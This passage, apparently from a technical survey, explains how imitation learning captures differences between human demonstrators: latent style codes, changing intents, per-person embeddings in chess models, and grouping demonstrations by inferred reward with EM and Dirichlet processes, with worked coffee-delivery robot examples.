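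The demonstrators were again programs. For the walker, Wang and colleagues trained 60 policies with target speeds of −1, 0, 1 and 3 metres per second, and the codes clustered by speed. Demonstrations with nearby codes also tended to have similar movement styles, even at different speeds. For a robot arm, each policy reached for its own target, and moving from one code to another shifted the end of the reach from one target towards the other. The code therefore contained the goal of the movement as well as its style.

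Sometimes a style code contains very little information. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) introduced ACT, a widely used robot policy that predicts chunks of actions and has an encoder that produces a "style variable". In the original test, removing the encoder cut success from 35% to 2% when the policy was trained on human demonstrations. Kang (2026) repeated this test with the original code in *The Latent That Never Was* and did not find the same drop, though smaller effects remain possible. The style variable did little to help the policy reconstruct the demonstrated actions. ACT also sets it to zero when controlling the robot, so users cannot select a style with it.

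### Intents that change during a task

All of these methods hold the code fixed, but people often change their plans partway through. *IDIL* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2024) replaces the fixed code with an intent $x$ that can change at every step. Here "intent" means only a person's current approach, such as which of three cups to carry next, while the task intent of delivering all three stays the same.

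IDIL learns a policy $\pi(a\mid s,x)$ and a rule $\zeta(x'\mid s,x)$ for how intents change. It first uses the current model to find the most probable sequence of intents behind each demonstration. Treating these guesses as recorded intents, it updates the policy to match how often each state, action and intent occur together, then updates $\zeta$ to match how often one intent follows another in each state. These three steps repeat, and under certain conditions they converge, though possibly only to a local optimum.

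Seo and Unhelkar compared IDIL with IQ-Learn, an imitation method that does not model intents. IDIL also uses IQ-Learn inside its updates. In the landmark tasks, a scripted demonstrator visits several places in any order. In the box task, people worked with a robot to move boxes to a truck. The table shows average reward.

| Task | Demonstrators | IQ-Learn | IDIL | IDIL, intents labelled in 20% of demonstrations |
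|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three landmarks | 22.3 | 6.1 | 20.6 | 22.3 |
| Five landmarks | 40.1 | −10.9 | 27.9 | 32.8 |
| Moving boxes | −67.6 | −65.6 | −68.3 | −68.2 |

Modelling intents made a large difference on the landmark task, where two demonstrators in the same place may head in opposite directions. It did not improve the reward on the only task in this comparison that used human data. On that task, the partly labelled version identified the current intent 60% of the time, against about 20% for guessing. This ability could still help a robot that works alongside people. The developer has to supply the set of possible intents in advance.

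### Styles that nobody demonstrated

If some carriers walk slowly and others quickly, a useful code might also produce the speeds in between. *Generalized Behavior Learning from Diverse Demonstrations* (Sreeramdass, Paleja et al., 2025) shows that InfoGAIL's bonus does not reliably produce such a code. In the paper's simple maze, demonstrators travel from a fixed start to a goal and cross the middle at different heights. With a high weight on the bonus, $Q$ assigned very different codes to almost identical positions near the start. The policy could therefore earn the bonus with small deviations unrelated to how the demonstrators differed. When the codes were forced to change smoothly with position, the paths spread out more evenly, but many no longer headed for the goal.

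Their method, Guided Strategy Discovery, learns a score $f(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 for how relevant each state-action pair is to the task. It splits the classifier's output into a part that ignores the code and a part that depends on it:

$$D(s,a,z)=\sigma\big(\lambda_S[f(s,a)+g(s,a,z)]+b\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability, and $\lambda_S$ and $b$ adjust the scale. Training penalises $g^2$, which pushes as much as possible into $f$. The intention is for $f$ to be high where all demonstrators go and throughout the areas where they differ. The method then limits how far the predicted code $\mu$ can move between successive pairs:

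$$\|\mu(s,a)-\mu(s',a')\|\le\lambda_C\,\|(s,a)-(s',a')\|\,f(s',a')$$

It enforces this limit most strongly when $f(s,a)$ is high. If the next step leads somewhere irrelevant, the code can hardly change, so going there does not help the policy look different.

Sreeramdass and colleagues tested this with scripted demonstrators that differed only in running speed, in where they placed an object, or in distance to the car ahead while overtaking. They left parts of each range out of the demonstrations, sampled up to 50 codes, and kept the one whose behaviour came closest to a missing value. The error was 18.3% lower than with the next best method for values between the demonstrated ones and 24.6% lower for values beyond them, although intermediate running speeds did not improve. They also used table-tennis strokes that an expert had demonstrated by moving a real robot arm. In simulation, the new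 method returned more balls than the alternatives did, and at more varied heights.

The score $f$ measures something narrower than task relevance. A tap on the cup counts as relevant whether every carrier does it, and so it lies where all demonstrators go, or three in ten do, and so it lies where they differ.

### What ends up in the code

With a discrete code, the developer's assumptions can decide which difference it represents. Suppose half of the carriers pass on the left, 30% tap the cup, and the two choices are independent. If the policy keeps these overall shares and $Q$ sees whole deliveries, the largest possible values of $L_I$ for a two-valued code are:

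| Assumed shares of the two codes | Code represents the route | Code represents the tap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 30% and 70% | 0.27 | 0.61 |

When the code's two values are equally common, the code captures the route. It fits tapping badly because the policy would have to tap on 60% of deliveries under one value, and never under the other, to keep the overall share at 30%. Always tapping under one value would make the code clearer, but half of all deliveries would then contain a tap. When the values have shares of 30% and 70%, the code captures tapping instead.

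A tapping code may still lose in practice, because $Q$ takes only one state-action pair at a time as input. If a delivery lasts 100 steps and the tap shows in two of them, the average bonus for a tapping code falls to about 0.01. A code for a route that shows in 30 steps has an average bonus of about 0.08, even with the less favourable shares, and walking speed shows in nearly every step. InfoGAIL's shortcut therefore favours differences that show in many steps, which may be why codes often capture speed or lane and seldom a brief habit.

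Starting position is especially a problem for encoders that read a whole demonstration. If each carrier recorded in a different corner of the kitchen, the corner predicts the rest of that person's behavior, and the code can store only the corner. When the robot starts from another corner with the same code, the policy receives a combination of code and position that never occurred in training. InfoGAIL avoids the simplest form of this problem because it draws the code independently of the starting state.

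A code can also store part of the task, as it did with the reaching arm. If some carriers were told to bring the coffee to the counter and others to the table, but the policy's input omits those orders, the destination is the most useful thing for the code to store. A robot that draws its code at random then chooses between the counter and the table at random.

Even when a code separates styles well, its values have no fixed meaning. Swapping "code 1" and "code 2" throughout the networks leaves the objective unchanged, so code 1 may stand for left in one training run and right in the next. Seo and Unhelkar needed labels on 20% of the demonstrations to match the learned intents to the real ones. The number of code values is also assumed. In the circle, racing and four-class tests, it equalled the number of behaviours to find, but a developer with recordings from ten strangers would not know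 that number.

### Why more data does not settle the meaning

Suppose half of the carriers pass on the left and half on the right, half use a lid, and the two choices are independent. A two-valued code could represent the side or the lid. It could also represent a combination of the two, with one value for carriers who pass on the left with a lid or on the right without one, and the other value for everyone else. All three codes reproduce the recordings equally well and reach the maximum of 0.69.

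A representation is disentangled if each of its dimensions corresponds to one underlying factor, such as walking speed. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that any set of two or more independent continuous factors can be scrambled in infinitely many ways so that every new dimension depends on every old factor, while their overall distribution stays the same. A model built on the scrambled factors produces exactly the same data.

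The simplest case has two factors, walking speed $u$ and cup height $v$, each following a standard bell curve. The new codes

$$z_1=\frac{u+v}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2=\frac{u-v}{\sqrt2}$$

are also independent standard bell curves. A policy can undo the scrambling internally and fit the recordings equally well, but turning up $z_1$ now makes the robot walk faster and hold the cup higher. Unlimited recordings would not reveal which pair of dials is the right one. The theorem leaves room for success when the model and the data have additional structure, but someone has to assume that structure.

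Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods with 50 random seeds for each setting. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Adding the strength of the method's main penalty raised this to 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They also found no reliable way to recognise a good run without labels. Settings chosen because they did well on one dataset and measure matched or beat a random choice only 54.9% of the time on another dataset and measure. These were image models, but people who train style encoders on demonstrations also have to decide which run to trust.

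Later researchers have looked for assumptions strong enough to make the factors identifiable. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proves that they are, up to their order and scale, under two main conditions. Changing one factor must move the observation in a direction perpendicular to the effect of changing any other, and every combination of factor values must be possible, though the factors may be correlated. In experiments on artificial data, models with a penalty that enforced the first condition often came close to recovering the true factors. Models without the penalty fitted the data equally well but failed to recover the factors. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) also makes assumptions about how the factors act rather than about their statistics.

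This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which covers models without such conditions, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge. Recordings of people could easily break both conditions. Someone who walks faster may lower the cup to steady it, so that the effects of speed and height overlap. If slow walkers never hold the cup high, one combination is missing. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) offers a weaker guarantee, but it would not help much here because it recovers factors only up to an affine transformation, which still permits the mixture of speed and height described above.

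Extra information about the recordings can replace some of these assumptions. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) proves that pairs of observations that share some factors can make the factors identifiable. Two deliveries by the same carrier might form such a pair, if the carrier's style stayed the same. InfoGAIL is trained without that information.

### Choosing among the codes

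A working style code lets the developer control variation. To build a robot that delivers coffee without tapping, the developer can run the policy once with each code, watch the results, and stop using any code that produces tapping. To simulate a crowd, the developer keeps all the codes in use, in the right proportions.

Either way, the developer decides whether to keep the tap. Dropping a code also drops everything else it represents, which could include the only route past the stool on the right. If every code produces the tap, comparing the codes won't show that it is optional. The objective also scores a tap that settles a loose lid the same as one that does nothing, because both make the code equally easy to recover.

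## Models told who gave each demonstration

InfoGAIL has to infer styles from unlabelled recordings, but many datasets identify who made each one. These labels show which recordings come from the same person, so the learner can search for that person's regular habits directly.

### One network and a vector for each person

The usual design gives person $i$ a demonstrator embedding $e_i$, a short list of learned numbers. The policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s,e_i)$ receives this list along with the state, and everyone shares the weights $\theta$. Training is behaviour cloning with names attached:

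$$\max_{\theta,\,e_1,\dots,e_k}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}_i}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s,e_i)$$

Every recording adjusts the shared weights $\theta$, but only person $i$'s recordings adjust $e_i$. Therefore, $\theta$ tends to learn what helps predict everyone, such as how to hold a cup, and $e_i$ learns how person $i$ differs from that.

For a single decision, such as whether to tap the cup, the simplest version sets the log-odds that person $i$ taps to $b+e_i$, where $b$ is shared and $e_i$ is that person's embedding. If everybody taps, $b$ includes the tendency to tap, so the shared part contains conventions as well as the task. The split between $b$ and the embeddings is also not unique, because adding 1 to $b$ and subtracting 1 from every $e_i$ changes no prediction. A penalty on large embeddings makes it unique by keeping their average at zero, but an embedding still describes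 a person only relative to the other people in the dataset.

### People with few recordings

Someone who recorded two deliveries may have walked fast by chance. Suppose that carriers' usual speeds vary around the population mean $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $\tau=0.1$ metres per second, and that one carrier's speed varies between deliveries with a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.2$. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate of a person's departure from the mean after $n$ deliveries with average speed $\bar y_i$ is

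$$\hat e_i=\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2/\tau^2}\,(\bar y_i-\mu)$$

Here $\sigma^2/\tau^2=4$. After one delivery at 0.3 metres per second above the mean, the estimated offset is only 0.06. After 36 deliveries with the same average, it is 0.27. This pull towards the population mean, called shrinkage, keeps the policy from treating chance variation as style.

How far to shrink each person's estimate towards the average depends on how people differ. If three carriers in ten always tap and the rest never do, one delivery shows which kind of carrier made it. A method that assumes people's habits follow a bell curve would still pull its estimate for a known tapper towards the average, and the copy would tap only some of the time.

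For a newcomer, the developer can freeze the shared weights and search only for the embedding that makes the newcomer's few recordings most probable. Starting the search from a population value and stopping early has much the same effect as shrinkage toward that value.

### What chess players' names add

Chess offers the best measurements of how much it helps to tell a model who gave each demonstration, because some people have played tens of thousands of recorded games under identical rules. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) tested the Maia networks, each trained on players in one of nine rating bands. The networks predicted between 46% and 53% of human moves after the opening. Stockfish matched 33% to 41%, and the best version of Leela, a program that learned by playing against itself, matched 46%. Each Maia network did best on players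 close to its own band.

*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) copied individual players by fine-tuning all the weights of a trained Maia network separately for each of 400 players. The personal networks predicted their players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points better than the nearest population network. But the gain depended on having a huge number of games from each player. Accuracy rose from 52.8% to 58.0% for players with 40,000 games but fell from 52.7% to 49.7% for those with 1,000, probably because the network overfitted. Since each player had a separate network, nothing learned from one player's games could help predict another's moves.

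Embeddings allow that sharing. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) built Maia4All on Maia-2, a single network with one embedding for each of 11 rating bands. They first picked the players with the most games in each band as prototypes, 100 per band in the main setup. They gave each prototype player an embedding of 128 numbers, copied from the band's embedding, and then trained these embeddings and the shared weights together. This taught the network to respond to differences between individuals as well as between bands.

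For a newcomer, Maia4All freezes the shared weights and fits only the 128 numbers. It can start them from the newcomer's rating band or from similar prototypes. To start from prototypes, another network uses the newcomer's moves to estimate which prototypes play most like the newcomer, and takes a weighted average of their embeddings. The table shows how often each version predicted a newcomer's later moves.

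| Model | About 20 games | About 500 games |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, given only the rating band | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Personal embedding, no prototype stage | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Maia4All, started from the rating band | 52.5% | 53.1% |
| Maia4All, started from similar prototypes | 53.2% | 53.7% |

Freezing the shared weights helped when data were scarce. With 20 games, also adjusting them lowered accuracy from 53.2% to 53.0%, but with 500 games it raised accuracy from 53.7% to 54.0%.

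The gain of under two points from 20 games should be judged against a ceiling well below 100%, because amateurs don't always play the same move in the same position. With more data per person the gain is larger. In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) fitted style vectors for 47,864 players. A player's vector sets the strength of each adjustment to the network, and all players share the same set of adjustments. The network's average accuracy was 59.0% with the vectors and 54.4% without them.

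Population models have improved too. *Chessformer* (2026) introduced Maia-3, which has a reported accuracy of 57.1%. *Matilda* (2026) describes it as the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. This figure is not directly comparable with the others because the test games differ, but a better population model may leave less for a personal embedding to add.

### Whether predicting moves measures style

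Suppose a player faces the same position many times and plays one move 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. A model that always predicts the first move is right 60% of the time. A model that copies the player's proportions exactly is right only $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of the time. The first model therefore has higher accuracy, even though the second matches the player's behavior more closely.

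Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, make this objection and propose a different measure. They compress each move, represented by the board before and after it, to a point on a 15-by-15 grid. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how a player's and a model's moves are distributed over the grid. They froze Maia-2 and trained one embedding for each of 16 champions. They also tried adding a limited search through future moves.

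| | Moves predicted | Divergence from the player's games |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| With a personal embedding | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| With a personal embedding and search | 26.3% | 0.101 |
| The player's own held-out games | – | 0.046 |

The version that predicted the fewest moves correctly had the best style by the new measure. However, the grid pools all positions, so a model can match the overall spread while playing the wrong moves in individual positions. Sogliuzzo and colleagues also warn that search and compression may simply smooth the distributions and make them look more alike. The program plays the champion's move only about a quarter of the time, so it is hard to accept it as a better copy of the champion on this evidence.

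A simpler answer to the 60/40 problem is to score the probability that the model gives to the move actually played. On average, the logarithm of this probability is highest when the model's proportions match the player's. Tang and colleagues report a version of this score called perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely moves that would leave the model as uncertain. With 20 games, personal embeddings lowered perplexity from 4.53 to 4.30, so the gain in their study does not depend on counting only the top prediction. But a score for single moves is weak evidence of whether the moves in a whole game fit together as they do in the player's games.

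### An embedding for nobody in particular

A robot that delivers coffee usually doesn't need to imitate any one person, but the policy still requires a value for $e$. Using the average of everyone's embeddings may not produce average or even sensible behaviour, although it seems like a neutral choice.

Suppose the embedding is −1 for a carrier who passes the stool on the left and +1 for one who passes on the right, and the policy outputs one steering value. In front of the stool, these two functions fit the recordings equally well:

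$$f(e)=e\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(e)=e+3(1-e^2)$$

Both functions steer at −1 for the first person and +1 for the second. At the average embedding of 0, the first function steers at 0, into the stool, and the second function steers at 3, more sharply than anyone did. No recording has an embedding of 0, so the data don't favor either function.

A policy that outputs probabilities can behave better, but it still doesn't reproduce the population. In the tapping model, averaging the embeddings averages people's log-odds instead of their probabilities. If three tappers have log-odds of +6 and seven non-tappers have −6, the average is −2.4, which gives a tap on 8% of deliveries instead of 30%. If six people in ten tap, the result is 77% instead of 60%. The average embedding acts like a softened majority vote, making rare habits rarer and common ones more common. The size of this effect depends on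 how large the log-odds happen to grow in training. At ±12, each person's behaviour would be almost unchanged, but the tap rate in the first example would drop from 8% to 0.8%.

In chess, averaging players' style vectors works much better than these examples suggest. Omi and colleagues merged the games of pairs of players and fitted a new vector to each merged set, which came out close to the average of the two players' own vectors. When they moved gradually from a weaker player's vector to a stronger player's, the win rate against the stronger player rose roughly linearly. They could also steer a player's style toward a trait, such as endangering the king, by taking the average vector of players who scored highly on it, subtracting the population average, and adding the difference to the player's vector. With tens of thousands of players, there may be real people near most of the points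 between any two vectors, but we can't assume this for a robot dataset with ten demonstrators.

An embedding that describes a group can work less well after the network is retrained. When Tang and colleagues gave their retrained network the old embedding for a newcomer's rating band, without fitting the embedding further, accuracy was 50.1%, below the 51.5% that the original Maia-2 achieved with the same kind of embedding. The shared weights had probably adapted to the prototypes' embeddings while the old band embeddings stayed the same.

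Which embedding to use depends on the aim. To do the task well, a developer can run the policy with each real person's embedding and keep the one that succeeds most often, although this also keeps that person's habits. To simulate a crowd, the developer can draw one real embedding for each simulated carrier and hold it fixed, which preserves the link between passing on the left and tapping. The developer can also replace the name in a random share of the training recordings with a common "nobody" embedding, which learns the pooled policy and has the advantages and dangers of pooling.

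### A style control for several tasks

If a person's style carries over from one task to another, a robot could learn it once and use it in every task. In *PECAN*, Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey (2024) try to build a style space that works across tasks in this way. A teacher labels a few demonstrations of different tasks as having the same extreme style, for example the deliveries and the pours in which the arm keeps furthest from the user. The labels don't name the demonstrators.

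One encoder reads a demonstration and outputs a task code, which takes one of a fixed number of values. A second encoder outputs a style code between −1 and 1 in each dimension. A decoder has to reconstruct the demonstration from the two codes, and a classifier has to recover the style label from the style code alone. Training minimises the sum of their errors:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{\xi}\big\|\xi-\phi(z_{\text{task}},z_{\text{style}})\big\|^2+\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$$

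where $\xi$ is a demonstration and $\phi$ is the decoder. The second term pushes a distant delivery and a distant pour towards the same style code. The decoder can then tell them apart only by their task codes, so the task encoder has to separate the tasks even though nobody labelled them. The same term also pushes opposite extremes to opposite ends of the space. Intermediate styles usually fell in order between them, but this was an experimental finding and the theory doesn't guarantee it.

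In the first user study, 14 people used a slider to set how far a robot arm stayed from them while it handed over a plate, placed a cup and poured coffee. They could preview the first two tasks in simulation but had to set the pouring style from experience. They needed fewer attempts at pouring with PECAN than with an earlier method trained on task labels, and 11 of the 14 preferred PECAN.

The second study compared PECAN with a system that shows people pairs of simulated drives and infers their preference from their choices. Ten people needed an average of 6.1 attempts with PECAN and 7.2 with the other system, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a follow-up, ten new people practised with each system for ten minutes, then needed 2.1 attempts per target with PECAN and 3.9 with the other system. Nine of them preferred PECAN.

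In all three studies, the researchers chose the target styles at random. The results therefore show that people can use the control to find a given distance or speed, but not that the space captures the styles people have when nobody asks them to demonstrate an extreme.

### Separating a preference from its surroundings

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robots can learn a way of acting separately from the task. The benchmark has 312 simulated tasks and 37 preferences, such as moving slowly, picking up a mug by its handle, or choosing red objects. A written preference replaces the demonstrator embedding. Task success and preference satisfaction are scored separately, but a preference counts as satisfied only if the task succeeds.

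The two scores can differ widely. Before any training on preferences, the best of six robot models completed 97.5% of the tasks with a preference about motion but scored only 24.4% on satisfaction, because it mostly did the task and ignored the preference. Fine-tuning raised the satisfaction score across all kinds of preference to 82.5%, but the score was 28.4% when the same tasks and preferences were tested in unfamiliar layouts.

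One reason may be that a network can link the behaviour to the surroundings instead of to the stated preference. If every demonstration in one kitchen avoids the stove, the network can predict the detour from the kitchen alone, without using the words "keep away from the stove". Li and colleagues added recordings of the same tasks in the same layouts without a preference. At a comparable total amount of data, this improved the results without any new layouts. It probably helped because the layout no longer predicted the behaviour, so the network had to use the words. The equivalent with human demonstrators would be to record people with different styles in the same kitchen.

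Combining preferences was harder. After learning two preferences separately, the model satisfied both together in 25.0% of trials. After learning one preference alone and the same one together with a second, it never satisfied the second by itself, although it completed the task 37.5% of the time. This suggests that removing one habit from a person's style while keeping the rest may be difficult, since that also requires the model to separate combined preferences.

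Conflicting instructions often led to failure. When a preference contradicted the task, the model did the task in 33.3% of trials, followed the preference in 29.2%, and did neither in 37.5%. When two preferences contradicted each other, task success fell from 73% to 66%, and the model did not consistently follow one preference over the other. A planning program generated the demonstrations, so these experiments do not cover the irregular behavior of real people or the problem of inferring unstated preferences.

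### What a name can stand for

Besides style, demonstrators may differ in where they record, what equipment they use, which tasks they receive, and how skilled they are. A demonstrator's embedding can store any of this information if it helps predict that person's actions.

Suppose Anna carries coffee at 0.8 metres per second in a narrow kitchen and Ben carries it at 1.2 in a wide one. These recordings cannot show how much of the difference of 0.4 is personal. If both people record in both kitchens, the effects come apart:

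| | Narrow kitchen | Wide kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Now the person and the kitchen each account for 0.2. Without this crossing, a robot that uses Ben's embedding in the narrow kitchen may walk too fast for the space.

Labels for style have the same weakness, because PECAN separates whatever the labels separate. In one simulation, Nemlekar and colleagues used three different robot arms as the "tasks" and the position of the target bin as part of the "style", and PECAN learned a space for these as well.

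Chess removes many of these confounds, since the board and the rules never change, but skill is still a confound. When Tang and colleagues plotted newcomers' starting embeddings in two dimensions, the players were ordered largely by strength. Maia-2 treats everyone rated above 2000 alike, so part of the gain from a personal embedding may come from a finer estimate of skill.

Recognising a person is also weak evidence that a model has captured their style. Given 100 games by one of 400 players, the personal networks of McIlroy-Young and colleagues identified the player 98% of the time. Without the first 30 half-moves of each game, accuracy fell to 55%. Some of the drop occurs because fewer moves remain, but the networks probably identified players largely by their choice of opening. Openings are a real difference in strategy, but a narrower one than people usually mean by a playing style.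 The networks also learned personal errors. Using only serious mistakes, they identified the player 98.9% of the time, so a faithful personal model is likely to copy a person's blunders too.

A stronger test is to give the model the embedding of another person, preferably one of similar skill, and check whether its predictions get worse. *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) does something similar with eight elite players. The models learned each player only from games against outsiders, then played one another in simulation. Hanna compared the results with 1,609 real games among the eight players, all held out of training. With one of the two methods, the correct matching of models to players reproduced the real choice of openings better than any of the other 40,319 possible matchings. Neither general skill nor a generic benefit of personalisation would explain this result.

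But which aspects of play the models captured depended on how the player's vector entered the network. One method replaced the network's rating input with the vector and mainly improved the match to real wins, draws and losses. The other used the vector to adjust the scores of five candidate moves and mainly improved the match to real openings. A good match on one aspect of behaviour is therefore not evidence that the vector has captured the rest.

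The corresponding test for robots would be to fit a person's embedding to recordings from one kitchen and check it against the same person's recordings from another. The test would also have to rule out clues in the images that reveal who is demonstrating. If the camera shows each person's sleeves, the network can recognise the demonstrator without the embedding. Swapping embeddings may then change nothing, even though the network has learned everyone's habits.

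## Grouping demonstrations by the reward they seem to pursue

Knowing who gave a demonstration helps little when one person pursues different goals on different days. Someone may drive carefully to the shops on Monday and rush to a meeting on Tuesday. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) therefore groups demonstrations by the reward that best explains them, without using names or labels.

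Their model is a mixture in which each recording belongs to one of $K$ hidden groups. Group $j$ has its own reward weights $\theta_j$ and makes up a share $\rho_j$ of the data. Unlike a style code, which selects a policy directly, a group determines a reward from which the policy is derived. A robot can therefore work out what members of a group would do in a situation that none of them recorded.

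### Expectation-maximisation over rewards

The model assumes that people choose better actions more often. Let $Q_\theta(s,a)$ be the reward for an action plus the discounted reward that follows it. The policy is then

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a')}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how consistently people take the best action. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used 0.5 for everyone.

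Given the groups, ordinary IRL could find their rewards. Given the rewards, Bayes' rule could assign the recordings to groups. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from random rewards and alternates between the two. It first computes the responsibility $z_{ij}$, the probability that recording $\tau_i$ belongs to group $j$:

$$z_{ij}=\frac{\rho_j\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau_i}\pi_{\theta_j}(a\mid s)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\rho_l\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau_i}\pi_{\theta_l}(a\mid s)}$$

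It then updates the shares and rewards, counting each of the $N$ recordings in proportion to its responsibilities:

$$\rho_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N z_{ij},\qquad \theta_j=\arg\max_\theta\sum_{i=1}^N z_{ij}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau_i}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The reward update is ordinary IRL with weighted recordings. The rounds can end at a local optimum, where no small change improves the fit but a very different grouping would.

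### One round with three deliveries

Suppose the kitchen floor has three wet patches, and a coffee carrier can walk around each patch or through it. One delivery goes around all three patches, one goes around two, and one goes around none. EM starts with two candidate rewards and equal shares. The careful reward assigns $\ln4\approx1.39$ to going around a patch, and the indifferent reward assigns 0. With $\beta=1$ and no later consequences, the chance of going around a patch is 0.8 under the careful reward and 0.5 under the indifferent one.

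| Delivery | Probability under the careful reward | Probability under the indifferent reward | Responsibility of the careful group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around all three | 0.512 | 0.125 | 0.80 |
| Around two, through one | 0.128 | 0.125 | 0.51 |
| Through all three | 0.008 | 0.125 | 0.06 |

The careful group's new share is $(0.80+0.51+0.06)/3\approx0.46$. Its weighted deliveries go around a patch $(0.80\times3+0.51\times2)/(3\times1.37)\approx83\%$ of the time, so its reward for going around rises to about 1.6. The other group's weighted deliveries go around 32% of the time, so its reward falls from 0, which was indifferent, to about −0.7. That reward now seems to favor crossing wet floors, because a single delivery has most of the group's weight.

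In the next round, the careful group's responsibilities become 94%, 58% and 1%, so the groups are separating. A single reward fitted to all three deliveries would show almost no preference, giving going around a value of only $\ln(5/4)\approx0.22$, because five of the nine choices were to go around.

### The first experiments

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the method on a similar problem, a five-by-five grid with puddles. Five paths came from an expert who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. Run with five groups, EM produced two distinct policies and three copies, and it divided ambiguous paths between groups. The extra groups did no harm here, but the researchers had to match groups to experts by hand.

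In a highway simulator, one person then imitated four kinds of driver, who differed in whether they avoided or sought collisions and whether they minded leaving the road. EM sorted the drives into six groups. Given a new drive $\tau$, the researchers averaged the groups' rewards according to how well each group explained it:

$$r'(s,a)=\sum_j P(\theta_j\mid\tau)\,r_{\theta_j}(s,a)$$

The best policy for this averaged reward did better than a policy learned from the new drive alone or from all the drives pooled. The test was fairly easy, since two of the four drivers crashed into other cars on purpose.

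Averaging rewards is safer than averaging actions. Suppose one reward gives 1 point for passing the stool on the left, another gives 1 point for passing on the right, and neither gives any for hitting it. If both rewards are equally likely, passing on either side averages 0.5 points and hitting the stool averages 0, so the best policy passes on one side.

### Letting the data set the number of groups

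EM needs $K$ in advance. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, replaced the fixed number with a Dirichlet-process mixture, which can always open another group. Before looking at the behaviour in one of $M$ recordings, the model gives these probabilities for where it belongs:

$$P(\text{existing group }j)=\frac{n_j}{M-1+\alpha},\qquad P(\text{new group})=\frac{\alpha}{M-1+\alpha}$$

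Here $n_j$ is the number of other recordings in group $j$, and $\alpha$ controls how readily new groups appear. If nine deliveries form groups of six and three and $\alpha=1$, the tenth has a 60% chance of joining the larger group, 30% of joining the smaller one and 10% of starting its own. The model then multiplies each chance by how probable the group's reward makes the recording. If the smaller group's reward makes the delivery four times as probable as the larger group's does, the delivery is twice as likely to belong to the smaller group as to the larger one.

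The algorithm repeatedly proposes a new group for each recording and accepts or rejects it according to the fit. It also adjusts each group's reward in small, partly random steps. The output is a sample of plausible groupings with their rewards, so it reflects uncertainty about the number of groups.

Choi and Kim compared the methods on ten sets of simulated highway driving, each with three recordings from each of three drivers. The loss in the table is the reward a driver would give up by following the learned policy instead of their own best policy.

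| Method | Average loss | Average number of groups found |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each recording | 0.52 | – |
| EM with at most three groups | 4.53 | 2.2 |
| EM with at most six groups | 0.89 | 3.1 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior on rewards | 0.35 | 3.3 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior on rewards | 0.36 | 3.1 |

EM did worst when it had the correct number of groups. It often got stuck at a local optimum that merged different drivers, and extra groups made this less likely. Even so, fitting every recording separately beat both versions of EM.

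The researchers also used three recorded runs from each of four players of a Mario game: an expert, a coin collector, an enemy killer and a player who avoided both coins and enemies. They restarted EM 100 times, but with a limit of eight groups it still put two of the enemy killer's runs with those of the player who avoided enemies. The Dirichlet process put one of the coin collector's runs in the expert's group, which Choi and Kim count as its only mistake. It also split the enemy killer's three runs into two groups with much the same goal. Both groups' rewards favoured killing enemies and penalised collecting coins, by 1.00 in one group and 0.42 in the other.

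### Choosing the number of groups

A Dirichlet process does not leave the number of groups entirely to the data. Before it sees any behaviour, the expected number for $M$ recordings is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+m-1}$$

Under the prior, 100 recordings are expected to form about 5 groups with $\alpha=1$ and about 16 with $\alpha=5$. The recorded behaviour can override that expectation, but it may not if the recordings are short or ambiguous.

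The most useful number of groups also depends on how much data there is. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) varied the number of groups in an EM method applied to five simulated drivers. Two groups recovered the drivers' rewards best with 100 decisions per driver, but one group for each driver was best with 10,000. The number of groups that performs best therefore isn't necessarily the number of different goals people have.

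Members of a small group can also be mistaken for members of a large one. Suppose the careful group makes 95% of coffee deliveries. A delivery that goes around one wet patch and through two is 3.9 times as probable under the indifferent reward. If each group made half the deliveries, the indifferent group would receive 80% of the responsibility for this one, but with a 5% share it receives only 17%. Longer recordings reduce this problem. A delivery that goes around 15 patches and through 15 is about 800 times as probable under the indifferent reward, which easily outweighs the difference in shares.

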